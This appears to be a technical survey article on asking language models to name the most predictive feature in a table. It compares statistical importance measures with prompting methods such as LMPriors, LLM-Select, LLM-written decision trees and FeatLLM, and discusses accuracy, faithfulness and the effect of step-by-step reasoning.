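# Asking a language model for the most predictive feature: methods, accuracy and faithfulness

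## What does it mean for a feature to be the most predictive?

Feature selection means choosing the variables in a dataset that best predict an outcome. Statisticians have developed methods for this over several decades, and nearly all of them rely on calculations from the data. Since about 2022, researchers have also tried asking a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing) to pick a variable.

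For example, a bank might keep a table of past loans with one row per applicant. The columns hold the applicant's features (income, age, years in the current job, loan size and current account balance) and the target, which is the outcome to predict, in this case whether the applicant defaulted. A predictor is any rule that takes an applicant's features and returns a forecast, such as a regression formula, a collection of decision trees, or a language model that reads the features as text.

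A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no worked or labelled examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few. For the bank, a zero-shot prompt might list the column names, describe the target and ask which column best predicts default. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) mostly used prompts of this kind and never gave its models a row of the training data. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. For example, the model might write a few sentences on why a low balance could come before missed payments, then answer "balance". The technique began with few-shot prompts whose examples included reasoning, but an instruction to think step by step can also produce it without examples. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, so *LLM-Select* averaged the scores from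 five responses.

### Three kinds of importance

Data importance is how much a feature helps predict the target in a given dataset. It can differ between two tables with the same column names, because the tables can hold different patterns. For example, if a bank has always turned away people with low incomes, income may predict little among the borrowers it accepted.

A particular predictor's reliance on a feature is how much its output or accuracy changes when someone removes or alters that feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) stresses that many predictors may fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. For example, one model of default may rely on the account balance, while an equally accurate model relies on income and years in the job.

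Stated importance is the score, rank or choice that a language model gives a feature in words. Researchers can check it against the data, another predictor or the language model's own predictions. Checking it against the data shows whether the model picked a useful feature. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) did this in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* by training one fixed type of predictor on the features that language models chose and on those that statistical methods chose, then comparing performance. Checking it against another predictor shows whether the language model can identify what drives a system other than itself, such as the one behind a credit score that the bank buys. Checking it against the language model's own predictions tests faithfulness, which is the agreement between what a model states about its predictions and what drives them.

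These checks can disagree. Suppose a language model names the account balance as the most predictive feature, and the balance is the best predictor in the bank's records, but the model's own forecasts don't change when the balance does. Its answer is correct about the data but unfaithful as an explanation of its forecasts. The answer may well still convince a loan officer. This quality is called plausibility, and an explanation can have it whether or not it is faithful.

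### How statisticians measure it

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) sorts selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods. A filter chooses features before training, independently of the predictor. A wrapper trains a predictor on different subsets of the features and scores each subset by how well that predictor performs. An embedded method selects features during training. A language model that names a feature from the column names alone works like a filter, except that its ranking comes from text rather than a calculation on the table.

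Mutual information is a common filter criterion. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If the feature and the target are independent, the fraction is 1 everywhere, so the sum, which is the mutual information, is zero. Ranking features one at a time by mutual information misses any information about the target that they provide only in combination. In the standard example, the target is 1 exactly when two random binary features differ. Each feature alone provides 0 bits of information about the target, but the two together determine it completely.

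LASSO is an embedded method. It fits a linear regression while penalising the absolute size of the coefficients:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

The first term is the squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Robert Tibshirani (1996) explained geometrically why many coefficients are exactly zero. With two features, a limit on the sum of absolute coefficients confines the solution to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. The best fit inside the diamond is often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. On his prostate cancer data, the method kept three of eight predictors. The list of selected predictors doesn't show how heavily the fitted model relies on each one.

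Ablation removes a feature and measures what changes. In the usual statistical version the analyst trains a second predictor without feature *j* and compares the average losses, where a loss ℓ is any measure of how bad a prediction is:

$$A_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{-j}(X_{-j}),Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Backward elimination, a wrapper method, can repeat this step, dropping the least useful feature each time. Ablation ignores any information the removed feature shares with the remaining ones. It also involves two predictors, so Fisher and colleagues treat it as a measure of how much the training algorithm relies on the feature, rather than how much either predictor does. Ablation measures a predictor's reliance when the predictor stays fixed, as when the same language model reads a row with one column deleted.

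Permutation importance explains a predictor that is already trained. The analyst shuffles one column among the cases, leaves the predictor and the other columns alone, and records the rise in loss:

$$P_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}),Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column. Shuffling ignores the dependence between features, so it tests the predictor on impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a predictor subtracts one column from an identical column, so its output is always zero. Both columns are unrelated to the target, yet shuffling one of them raises the squared error from 1 to 3. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) also defines a conditional version, which shuffles the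 column while preserving its dependence on the other features.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also explains a trained predictor, one prediction at a time. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

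*F* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Features are added one at a time in random order, and each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when it is added. For one applicant, the shares add up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP does not take into account whether the prediction is correct. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the same rule to divide predictive power over the whole dataset among the features. If the model outputs the true probabilities and predictive power is measured with log loss, these shares add up to the mutual information between the full set of features and the target.

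### Scoring a choice

Researchers usually judge a set of selected features by training a predictor on it and testing that predictor on new cases. For a yes-or-no target, such as whether a borrower defaults, the common score is AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every risk score doesn't change the AUROC.

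Rank correlation compares two orderings of the features, for instance a language model's ranking and one from SHAP. It runs from -1, for reversed orders, to +1, for identical ones. With *n* features and no ties, the two usual versions are

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}\qquad\qquad \rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For Kendall's τ, *C* is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. For Spearman's ρ, *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. If two rankings of five features differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9. These values are the same whether the pair is at the top or the bottom of the list, so a ranking can have a high rank correlation with the correct one and still put the wrong feature first.

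### Two copies and a weaker feature

The measures can disagree widely even when the data are perfect, as in this example. The target is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest. Two features are exact copies of each other and match the target 80% of the time. A third feature matches the target 70% of the time and is independent of the copies given the target.

| Measure (bits) | Each copy | Third feature | Ranked first |
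|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, alone | 0.278 | 0.119 | the copies |
| Loss on removal from the full set | 0 | 0.077 | third feature |
| Shapley share | 0.132 | 0.091 | the copies |

The target starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing one copy reduces that to 0.722 bits, so a copy alone provides 0.278 bits. Removing one copy loses no information because the other carries the same information, whereas removing the third feature loses 0.077 bits that no other feature provides. In the Shapley calculation, the third feature is added first in a third of the possible orders, where it contributes 0.119 bits, and after at least one copy in the rest, where it contributes 0.077, so its average share is 0.091 bits. The copies split the rest of the 0.355 bits that the features provide together, so their shares depend on how many copies there are. With four copies instead of two, each would get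 0.067 bits and the third feature would have the largest share, at 0.085 bits, even though the extra copies add no information.

The choice of metric also matters. The best yes-or-no guess follows a copy and is right 80% of the time, with or without the third feature, so removing any one of the three features does not lower accuracy. But adding the third feature to a copy raises AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.86.

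Two predictors can make the same forecasts while relying on different features. Suppose a dataset contains two identical copies of a feature, and one predictor uses only the first copy while the other uses only the second. Their outputs never differ on real cases, so their ordinary forecasts can't show which copy each one uses. If the first copy is shuffled, the first predictor's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% and the second's stays the same. LASSO has a similar difficulty, since it can divide the weight between identical columns in any proportion without changing its objective. Ryan Tibshirani's *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) gives a case with five observations and ten features in which two algorithms solved the same LASSO problem, but one kept four features and the other kept three.

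Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and advise analysts to filter out duplicates first. Doing so resolves the disagreement in the example: with one copy gone, removing the other loses 0.236 bits, and all three measures rank it above the third feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also show that, under squared error and with ample data, conditional permutation and ablation with retraining estimate the same quantity up to a constant factor, so some disagreements between published rankings come from estimation rather than from different definitions of importance.

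Near-duplicate features are harder to deal with, and they are common in real tables. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features, including temperature and season. The model explained 90% of the variance on test data, but permutation importance and ablation still ranked the leading features differently. There also isn't always one right way to treat information that features share. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where floor area and number of rooms overlap. An analyst interested in unique contributions should give both features lower scores, but this isn't necessary if the goal is only good predictions. Similarly, a bank that can collect only one column should ask which predicts best alone, while a bank deciding which column to drop should ask what each adds to the rest.

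A prompt that asks for "the most predictive feature" doesn't specify a measure of predictiveness. Jeong and colleagues compared language models' scores with six standard measures, including mutual information, permutation importance and SHAP, and found that the scores didn't consistently match any of them. A fair test of a language model's choice therefore has to specify its measure. If the choice disagrees with one measure's ranking but agrees with another's, the disagreement is weak evidence of error.

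A feature can also predict an outcome without causing it. Ewald and colleagues give the example of symptoms, which help a doctor predict a disease, although treating them does nothing to the disease. In the bank's table, the best predictor of default might be the number of reminder letters sent, but sending fewer letters would not prevent defaults. To find out what would, the bank needs an experiment or prior knowledge of how the causes are related.

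## How is a language model asked to choose a feature?

Researchers have read a language model's choice of feature from the probabilities it assigns to its next word, a score or name in the text it generates, or the decision trees it writes. The procedures differ in how many features each prompt lists and whether the model's reasons come before or after its choice. Most procedures use only column names and descriptions.

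### A yes or no for each feature

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, used these probabilities directly. For each feature they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a prompt with a description of the task, four worked examples, and the feature's name and description. The prompt ended with the word "Answer:", so that the next token would normally be Y for an important feature or N for an unimportant one. The feature's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

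$$\text{score}=\log p(\text{Y}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{N}\mid\text{prompt})$$

If Y has a probability of 0.6 and N has 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The method keeps every feature whose score exceeds a threshold, but an analyst who wants only one can take the feature with the highest score. Two features that would both get a Y can still have different scores, and there is no generated text to parse. However, the method needs token probabilities, and Jeong and colleagues point out that commercial models often don't provide them.

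In the prompt for predicting breast cancer, the worked examples label lump size and skin discoloration Y, and the patient's name and birthplace N. A one-line explanation follows each answer, so GPT-3 scores a new feature without first generating any reasoning about it. The explanations in the examples can still influence that score. The explanation for birthplace is that it "cannot cause someone to get breast cancer", which is a reason about causation even though the task is prediction.

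To test whether the method could remove irrelevant columns, Choi and colleagues mixed the 30 features of a breast cancer dataset into a table of census records used to predict income. A classifier's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.1%, then returned to 89.5% when it used only the features the method selected. The test set had only about 114 rows, so the difference comes from five people. A larger experiment used 281 features from a US census survey to predict whether a Californian's commute took more than 20 minutes. Selecting features by GPT-3's scores left 59. Logistic regression was 95% accurate on those 59, 95% on the features LASSO chose, 94% on all 281 and 62% on 59 random features. Both experiments mostly test whether the method can discard irrelevant features, which is easier than picking the best of several relevant ones.

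### Scores, rankings and sequential choice

Jeong and colleagues proposed three procedures that need only the generated text. In the score procedure, each prompt gives one feature and the target, and the model returns a number from 0 to 1. The program keeps the features with the highest numbers. In the ranking procedure, a single prompt contains all the features and instructions to return them as a numbered list, most important first, with no features left out and no explanations.

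The sequential procedure is a conversation. The first message states that the user has used no features so far and that the AUROC is "N/A", lists the candidates, and asks which one to add. The model must reply with only a name. The researchers then train a simple regression on the chosen feature and measure its performance by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training data and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The next message reports the result and asks for another feature. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the program keeps only the most recent exchange.

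| Procedure | Candidates in each prompt | Prompts to choose 5 of 20 features | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMPriors | one | 20 | probabilities of Y and N |
| Score | one | 20 | a number |
| Ranking | all | 1 | an ordered list |
| Sequential | all not yet chosen | 5 | one name per prompt |

The first step of the sequential procedure is the most direct way to ask for a single feature. The prompt lists every candidate, and the model must choose exactly one before it has seen any results from the data. Because no features are in use yet, the best one to add is the one that predicts best alone, so "most predictive" has a definite meaning. From the second step on, the model must judge what each candidate would add to the features already chosen. The reported AUROC now gives it some information from the data, but only about how well the current set predicts, not about which candidate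 would improve it.

A ranking also puts one feature first, but the instructions don't define importance, so second place could mean the second-best feature alone or the one that predicts best when combined with the first. If the model scores each feature separately, features can tie for the highest score, which leaves no single choice.

Separate scores also can't account for duplicates, because each score depends only on the names of one feature and the target, not on the other features in the table. In the earlier example with two identical copies and a weaker third feature, a perfect scorer would give both copies the top score. An analyst who wanted two features would get both copies and miss what the weaker feature adds. This doesn't matter when the analyst wants only one feature, since either copy is the best choice. A prompt that lists all the features lets the model avoid duplicates,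 but only if it can recognize them from the names. In practice, scoring separately seems to do little harm, as the three procedures performed about equally well with GPT-4 on most of the datasets that Jeong and colleagues tested.

A newer variant gets all the scores from a single prompt. The prompt in *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists every feature with its description and tells the model to analyse how the features relate to the target before giving each one a weight. A program then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. Wang and colleagues added this prompt because the rest of their method queries the model one feature at a time, which may miss relationships between features. The language model also supplies typical feature values for each class. The program multiplies these values by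 the weights to build a profile of each class, then assigns new cases to the class they most resemble. The stated weights therefore help determine how much the predictor relies on each feature.

### A worked example

The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset covers 768 women, 268 of them with diabetes, and has eight features, including glucose, blood pressure, age and number of pregnancies. The score procedure works as follows with the templates that Jeong and colleagues published.

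1. The standing instructions tell the model to give each feature an importance score between 0 and 1 for predicting whether a patient has diabetes, along with its reasoning.
2. The format instructions ask for JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. They list a "reasoning" field and then a "score" field, and only the score is compulsory.
3. The user's message asks for a score and reasoning for one feature, such as "Number of times pregnant".
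4. The model replies. GPT-4 gave this feature 0.7 and explained that hormonal changes in pregnancy can make the body more resistant to insulin.
5. A program extracts the number and ignores the reasoning. It averages the numbers from five replies, then repeats the process for the other seven features, which makes 40 replies in all.
6. The program sorts the averages. If glucose averaged 0.9 and no other feature exceeded 0.8, the choice would be glucose.

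The order of the fields in a reply determines whether the written reasoning can influence the score. GPT-4 wrote the score first, although the format instructions listed the reasoning first. GPT-3.5 did the same and gave a score of 0.6. Two versions of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the reasoning first and then gave scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The program accepts either order because the fields have labels. GPT-4's remarks about hormones therefore can't have influenced its score, while Llama-2's reasoning could have. If these replies are typical, comparing the two models' scores also compares scoring before reasoning with scoring after it. Researchers who want a particular order have to check the raw text.

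The reasoning field also shouldn't be read as a calculation. When Jeong and colleagues asked the models how they had arrived at their numbers, the largest Llama-2 model's response described its 0.7 as a Shapley value, then stated that the model could not calculate one without data. GPT-3.5's explanation added 0.5 and 0.2 to get 0.7, then divided this by 0.7 and gave the result as 0.6, its original number, instead of 1.

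Some versions of the prompt add a worked example with reasoning. In the published template for the diabetes task, the example is about a defendant's year of birth and the risk of reoffending, and it is identical to the one in the template for a criminal justice dataset. If the researchers ran the template as printed, the diabetes result with examples provides little evidence of how much a relevant example helps.

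### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions about the features, such as whether glucose is above 140. Every case passes through the first question, called the root, so when a language model writes out a tree, the feature in the root is a natural candidate for the model's choice. A standard tree-building algorithm puts the best single split at the root, but a language model doesn't have to, so the root is weaker evidence of its choice than a direct answer.

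Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, asked for the whole tree at once. In the first prompt, they showed the model an example tree that classifies iris flowers, with petal width at the root. They then listed the new features with their units or categories, stated the target, and asked for a tree of limited depth "using the most important features". In a second prompt, they had the model turn its text tree into a Python function, which they ran on real cases. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview, and limited each tree to a depth of two, which allows at most three questions.

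Knauer and colleagues compared these trees with trees trained on data, using 13 public and two private datasets. Their main score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The language models' trees scored worse on average, with median differences from -0.22 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to -0.15 for o1-preview, but they scored better on 27% of the datasets. The choice of public datasets favoured the language models, because each dataset had at most 500 cases and a tree of depth two could fit its training data well. The results on the private datasets are more impressive because the models can't have encountered them in training. In predicting recovery from knee ligament injuries, GPT-4o's tree scored 0.66 and the trained tree 0.49. Giving the models a description of a bankruptcy dataset also raised the score on it by up to 0.18.

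The score for a whole tree is a poor measure of the choice of feature, because it also depends on the thresholds and the label at the end of each branch. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, where the target is the politician's party, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tree scored 0.11 and the trained tree scored 0.94. Random guessing between two parties would score much higher than Claude's tree. A likely explanation is that the tree split on an informative vote but assigned the wrong party to each branch. A researcher could judge the choice of feature separately by training a new predictor on the root feature.

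Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, leave the choice of feature to a formula. Their program first asks GPT-4o mini to propose a split for each feature, either a threshold or two groups of categories. It then asks for the probability of each class on both sides of the split. From these estimates it computes the Gini impurity of each branch, where *p* is the probability of a class:

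$$G=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

The impurity is 0 if all the cases in a branch belong to one class and 0.5 if two classes are equally likely. The program combines the impurities of the two branches with the harmonic mean, $2G_1G_2/(G_1+G_2)$, and splits on the feature with the lowest result. It repeats this within each branch until one class reaches a probability of 0.9 or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The model never names the most important feature, so the program chooses it by applying the formula to the model's probability estimates.

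For example, suppose the model estimates that 85% of patients with glucose above 140 have diabetes, and 20% of the rest. The impurities are 0.255 and 0.32, and their harmonic mean is 0.284. Suppose another split gives one branch with a 99% probability of diabetes and one with 50%. Its impurities are 0.02 and 0.5, and their harmonic mean is 0.038, so the program prefers this split. Carrasco and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to penalise unbalanced splits, but it favours them, because it stays close to the smaller of the two impurities. The usual method weights each branch by its number of cases. If the nearly pure branch held 1% of the patients, its split would score 0.495, which is worse than the glucose split. The program has no data for counting cases, though it could ask the model to estimate the size of each branch.

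The results varied widely between datasets. The table gives the accuracy of trees with a maximum depth of five, and of the same language model when it predicted the class directly from each row.

| Dataset | Language model's tree | Direct prediction | Tree trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Credit | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Weather | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
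| Liver damage | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Presidential approval | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

On the weather dataset, where the task is to tell sunny from rainy conditions, the tree was no more accurate than chance, although GPT-4o mini's direct predictions were 88% accurate. The model evidently had useful knowledge about the weather that the procedure failed to extract, so an inaccurate tree is weak evidence that a model doesn't know which features are important.

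### Naming the feature before predicting

The prompts so far are about a dataset in general. With a name-then-predict prompt, the model names a feature and makes a prediction for one case in the same reply. For the bank, the prompt could describe the columns and the target, give one applicant's row, and continue: "Name the one feature that best predicts default. Give your reasons. Then predict whether this applicant will default." The reply has three labelled parts, and a program reads the name and the prediction. With the reverse prompt, the model predicts first, then gives its reasons and names the feature.

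Since a model generates each token from the text before it, the order determines what each part can draw on. Let *x* be the prompt, *n* the name, *r* the reasons and *y* the prediction. When the name comes first, the probability of a reply is

$$p(n\mid x)\;p(r\mid x,n)\;p(y\mid x,n,r)$$

and when the prediction comes first, it is

$$p(y\mid x)\;p(r\mid x,y)\;p(n\mid x,y,r)$$

| Order of the reply | The name can draw on | The prediction can draw on |
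|---|---|---|
| Name, reasons, prediction | the prompt | the prompt, name and reasons |
| Reasons, name, prediction | the prompt and reasons | the prompt, reasons and name |
| Prediction, reasons, name | the prompt, prediction and reasons | the prompt |

Later text can't affect earlier text, so a model that is meant to choose a feature step by step has to give its reasons before it names the feature. If it names the feature first, the reasons can only justify a choice it has already made. If it makes the prediction first, naming a feature can't have influenced that prediction, and the model may pick whichever feature makes the prediction look sensible. For example, it could predict that an applicant with a low income and a healthy account balance will default, and then name income because it fits the prediction.

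When a model names a feature before making its prediction, the prediction can depend on that name but doesn't have to. The applicant's full row is still in the prompt, so the model can name the account balance and then base its prediction on income.

A model's internal calculations may also already favour a forecast when it names a feature, because it processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its reply. The simplest safeguard is to ask for the feature in one message and supply the applicant's row in the next, so that the choice can't depend on that applicant. Otherwise, the model might also name the feature that matters most for this applicant instead of the one that predicts best across the dataset.

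Reasoning models, such as o1-preview, generate a long chain of thought before the visible answer, and many services hide some or all of it. A prompt can control the order of the visible answer but not the order of everything the model generates, so an answer that names a feature first may still follow pages of reasoning and even a provisional forecast.

### Repeated runs and unusable answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still gave varying replies. Jeong and colleagues also tried a temperature of 0.5, again averaging five replies, because there may be several reasonable ways to think about a feature's importance. This approach is called self-consistency.

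Names can't be averaged, so a program has to count them. If four replies out of five name glucose and one names age, the program chooses glucose, and the 80% share roughly indicates how stable that choice is. Five runs are too few to measure the share precisely, because a model that names glucose half the time would name it at least four times in about 19% of sets of five runs.

The ranking of features also depends partly on the range of scores used in the prompt, which is arbitrary. Jeong and colleagues repeated their score procedure with ranges of 0 to 10 and 8 to 24 instead of 0 to 1. If the range had no effect, the rankings would be identical, but the average rank correlation with the original scores was below 1 for every model. It tended to be higher for larger models. A small gap between the top two scores therefore shouldn't count for much.

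A model that answers in free text may give a name that matches no column. For the diabetes data, it might answer "blood sugar" when the column is called "glucose", or "diet" when the table has no such column. A program can safely convert "blood sugar" to "glucose" if the researcher has listed the synonym in advance. It should count "diet" as a failure, because matching it to the most similar column name would record a choice the model didn't make. The score procedure avoids this problem because the program supplies each name.

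Comparing the probabilities of the candidate names would also rule out invented ones, but the first token can't distinguish names that begin with the same token. Choi and colleagues had this problem in a related task, where GPT-3 had to choose which of two variables causes the other. They normally compared the probabilities of each name's first token. When both names began with the same words, as with the temperature at one time and at the next, they added the shared words to the prompt and compared the first tokens that differed.

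Other answers fail because they break the required format or the logic of the task. Carrasco and colleagues found that their early prompts produced invalid thresholds, overlapping groups of categories, and probabilities so confident that many trees stopped after a single node. They rewrote the prompts to prevent this. Knauer and colleagues repeated their requests until they had five valid trees for each model and dataset, which took at most five extra attempts per tree. Retrying is reasonable, but the published scores then cover only the valid answers. If a model fails more often on unfamiliar datasets, leaving out the failures makes it look more reliable than it is, so papers should report the failure rate with the score.

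## Does step-by-step reasoning improve the choice?

Language models often do better at arithmetic and logic problems when they write out their reasoning first. Jeong and colleagues expected reasoning to matter for feature selection too, and tested this by varying the prompt for their score procedure. None of their changes consistently led to better features. However, every version of the prompt asked for reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

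### Six prompts and five models

The default prompt stated the task, asked for a score with reasons, and specified the output format. A second version added one worked example, a feature that a person had scored. A third added the example with written reasoning. The other three matched these but also included a short description of the dataset and how its owners had collected it.

Jeong and colleagues ran all six prompts on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2 (70, 13 and 7 billion parameters). They also compared two decoding strategies, greedy decoding (temperature 0) and self-consistency (temperature 0.5), which makes 60 combinations of prompt, strategy and model.

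To score a combination, they trained a regression on the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them, and plotted test performance against the share of features to get a selection curve. When performance is measured by AUROC, a larger area under the curve is better because it means fewer features are enough for good predictions. For numerical targets, they plotted the average error, so a smaller area is better. They reported the percentage improvement in area over the default prompt with greedy decoding, averaged across datasets.

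No prompt or decoding strategy helped all five models, and some made GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 worse. GPT-4 was much less sensitive to the prompt than the others. Extra context generally helped it, but only slightly.

The area is not very sensitive to the top choice, though. Suppose a table has ten features, and one prompt gives an AUROC of 0.80 at every point on the curve. Another prompt puts a weaker feature first, with an AUROC of 0.70, and the best feature second, so the rest of the curve is the same. The area is only 0.7% smaller. A change in the prompt could therefore matter to an analyst who wants a single feature but barely change the area.

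### Guided and unguided reasoning

The default prompt already asked for reasons, so testing it with and without worked examples compares guided reasoning with unguided reasoning. The worked examples may also have changed the order of the reply. GPT-4 gave its score first in the diabetes example, but the worked examples put the reasoning first, so a model that copied them would have reasoned before scoring.

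The version whose example contains only a score comes closest to a test without reasoning. It may have led some models to leave out their reasons, especially GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose format instructions required only the score. Only the raw replies would show how often this happened.

The content of the examples also matters. In the California housing template, the example gives median income a score of 0.9, which nearly supplies the answer if the analyst wants one feature. In the criminal justice template, the example gives year of birth a score of 0.1, partly because using it "may introduce unwanted biases". Possible bias is a reason not to use the feature, but it isn't evidence that the feature predicts poorly. Year of birth determines age, and younger people reoffend more often. A model that followed this example could give demographic features low scores for reasons unrelated to prediction.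 The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from better examples.

Guidance had a larger effect in a related task. In *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025), a language model creates new features from the existing columns, while a program guides it between six types of reasoning, such as deduction and induction. With a DeepSeek model, the new features improved a tree-based predictor by 4.95% over the original features, compared with 1.76% without the guidance. With Llama 3.3, the figures were 0.35% and -0.12%. The unguided models also wrote a chain of thought, so this again compares two kinds of reasoning.

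### Tests on newer models

Jeong and colleagues tested models from 2023, which predate reasoning models such as o1-preview. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that compares how a model chooses between a table's columns when reasoning is on and when it is off.

The closest test is about online shopping. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Meaningful Touchpoints in Conversion Attribution?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of a shopper's earlier clicks were related to a later purchase. For example, a click on a camera may be related to buying a memory card. Their benchmark has 1,000 purchases with about 70 earlier clicks each, and three people labelled every click. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the task both with and without their thinking mode.

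| Prompt | Average gain in F1 from thinking | Gain for GPT-5.5 | Gain for Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks at once | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| One click at a time | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |

These gains are small, and the prompt format mattered more. Across eight models, asking about one click at a time instead of all at once raised the average F1 from 0.65 to 0.70. Thinking helped more when the model had to go through a long list, and it helped the smaller Qwen models most. If the same is true of table columns, reasoning should help more when the model picks the best feature from a full list than when it scores each feature separately.

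That comparison has two limitations. The labels record which clicks people considered relevant, so a higher F1 means closer agreement with people, but not necessarily a better choice of clicks for predicting purchases. The models also had to find all the related clicks, not the single most informative one.

Training a model specifically for feature selection doesn't reliably help either. Memar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for useful selections and found no consistent gain.

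### Reasoning about features before making rules

Identifying important features first might improve the later prediction, even if reasoning does little for the choice of features. The clearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024). Its method, FeatLLM, gives GPT-3.5 a description of the task and the features, along with a few labelled rows. The model first uses general knowledge to write a short sentence on how each feature relates to the target. It then combines these sentences with the labelled rows to write ten rules for each class. For diabetes, one rule might be that glucose is above 140.

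GPT-3.5 then converts the rules into code, and a small model learns how much weight to give each one. The probability of class *k* is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_k=\sum_r \max(w_{kr},0)\,z_{kr}$$

where $z_{kr}$ is 1 if the case satisfies rule *r* for class *k* and 0 otherwise, and $w_{kr}$ is the weight. Negative weights count as zero, so satisfying a rule for diabetes can never make diabetes less likely. The program repeats the whole process 20 times, often with different subsets of the rows or features, and averages the predictions.

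With four labelled rows, FeatLLM had an average AUROC of 0.779 on 11 datasets. Logistic regression scored 0.655, and TabLLM, which fine-tunes a language model on the same rows, scored 0.703. FeatLLM differs from these methods in several ways, so Han and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and measured the change across 13 datasets.

| Labelled rows | AUROC of full method | Change without reasoning about features | Change without repetition |
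|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.757 | -0.050 | -0.054 |
| 8 | 0.773 | -0.036 | -0.070 |
| 16 | 0.784 | -0.015 | -0.067 |
| 32 | 0.803 | -0.024 | -0.074 |
| 64 | 0.814 | -0.017 | -0.061 |

Removing the reasoning step lowered performance at every size, by 0.028 on average. The loss was largest with four rows, where the standard error was 0.020. This makes sense if the step brings out general knowledge, which helps more when there is little data. Repetition improved performance by more than twice as much on average. The shortened prompt lacked only the reasoning step, so the loss is good evidence that writing about the features helped GPT-3.5 write rules.

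It is weaker evidence about choosing a feature, because a sentence such as "higher glucose makes diabetes more likely" also gives the direction of the rule. The step could improve the rules by getting these directions right, even if it doesn't help identify the most predictive feature.

Han and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant columns would mislead FeatLLM. They added columns from a census table to a heart disease dataset and gave each method eight labelled rows. FeatLLM's performance fell less than that of the other methods, and only 1–2% of its rules used the added columns. The researchers credit the reasoning step, but this test did not include a version of FeatLLM without it. FeatLLM could pick up false patterns when the added columns came from a closely related dataset.

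### Supplying the important words

*Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea on text, where the features are words. Its method, AMPLIFY, gets the important words from a much smaller model, usually GPT-2, in four steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune GPT-2 on the task.
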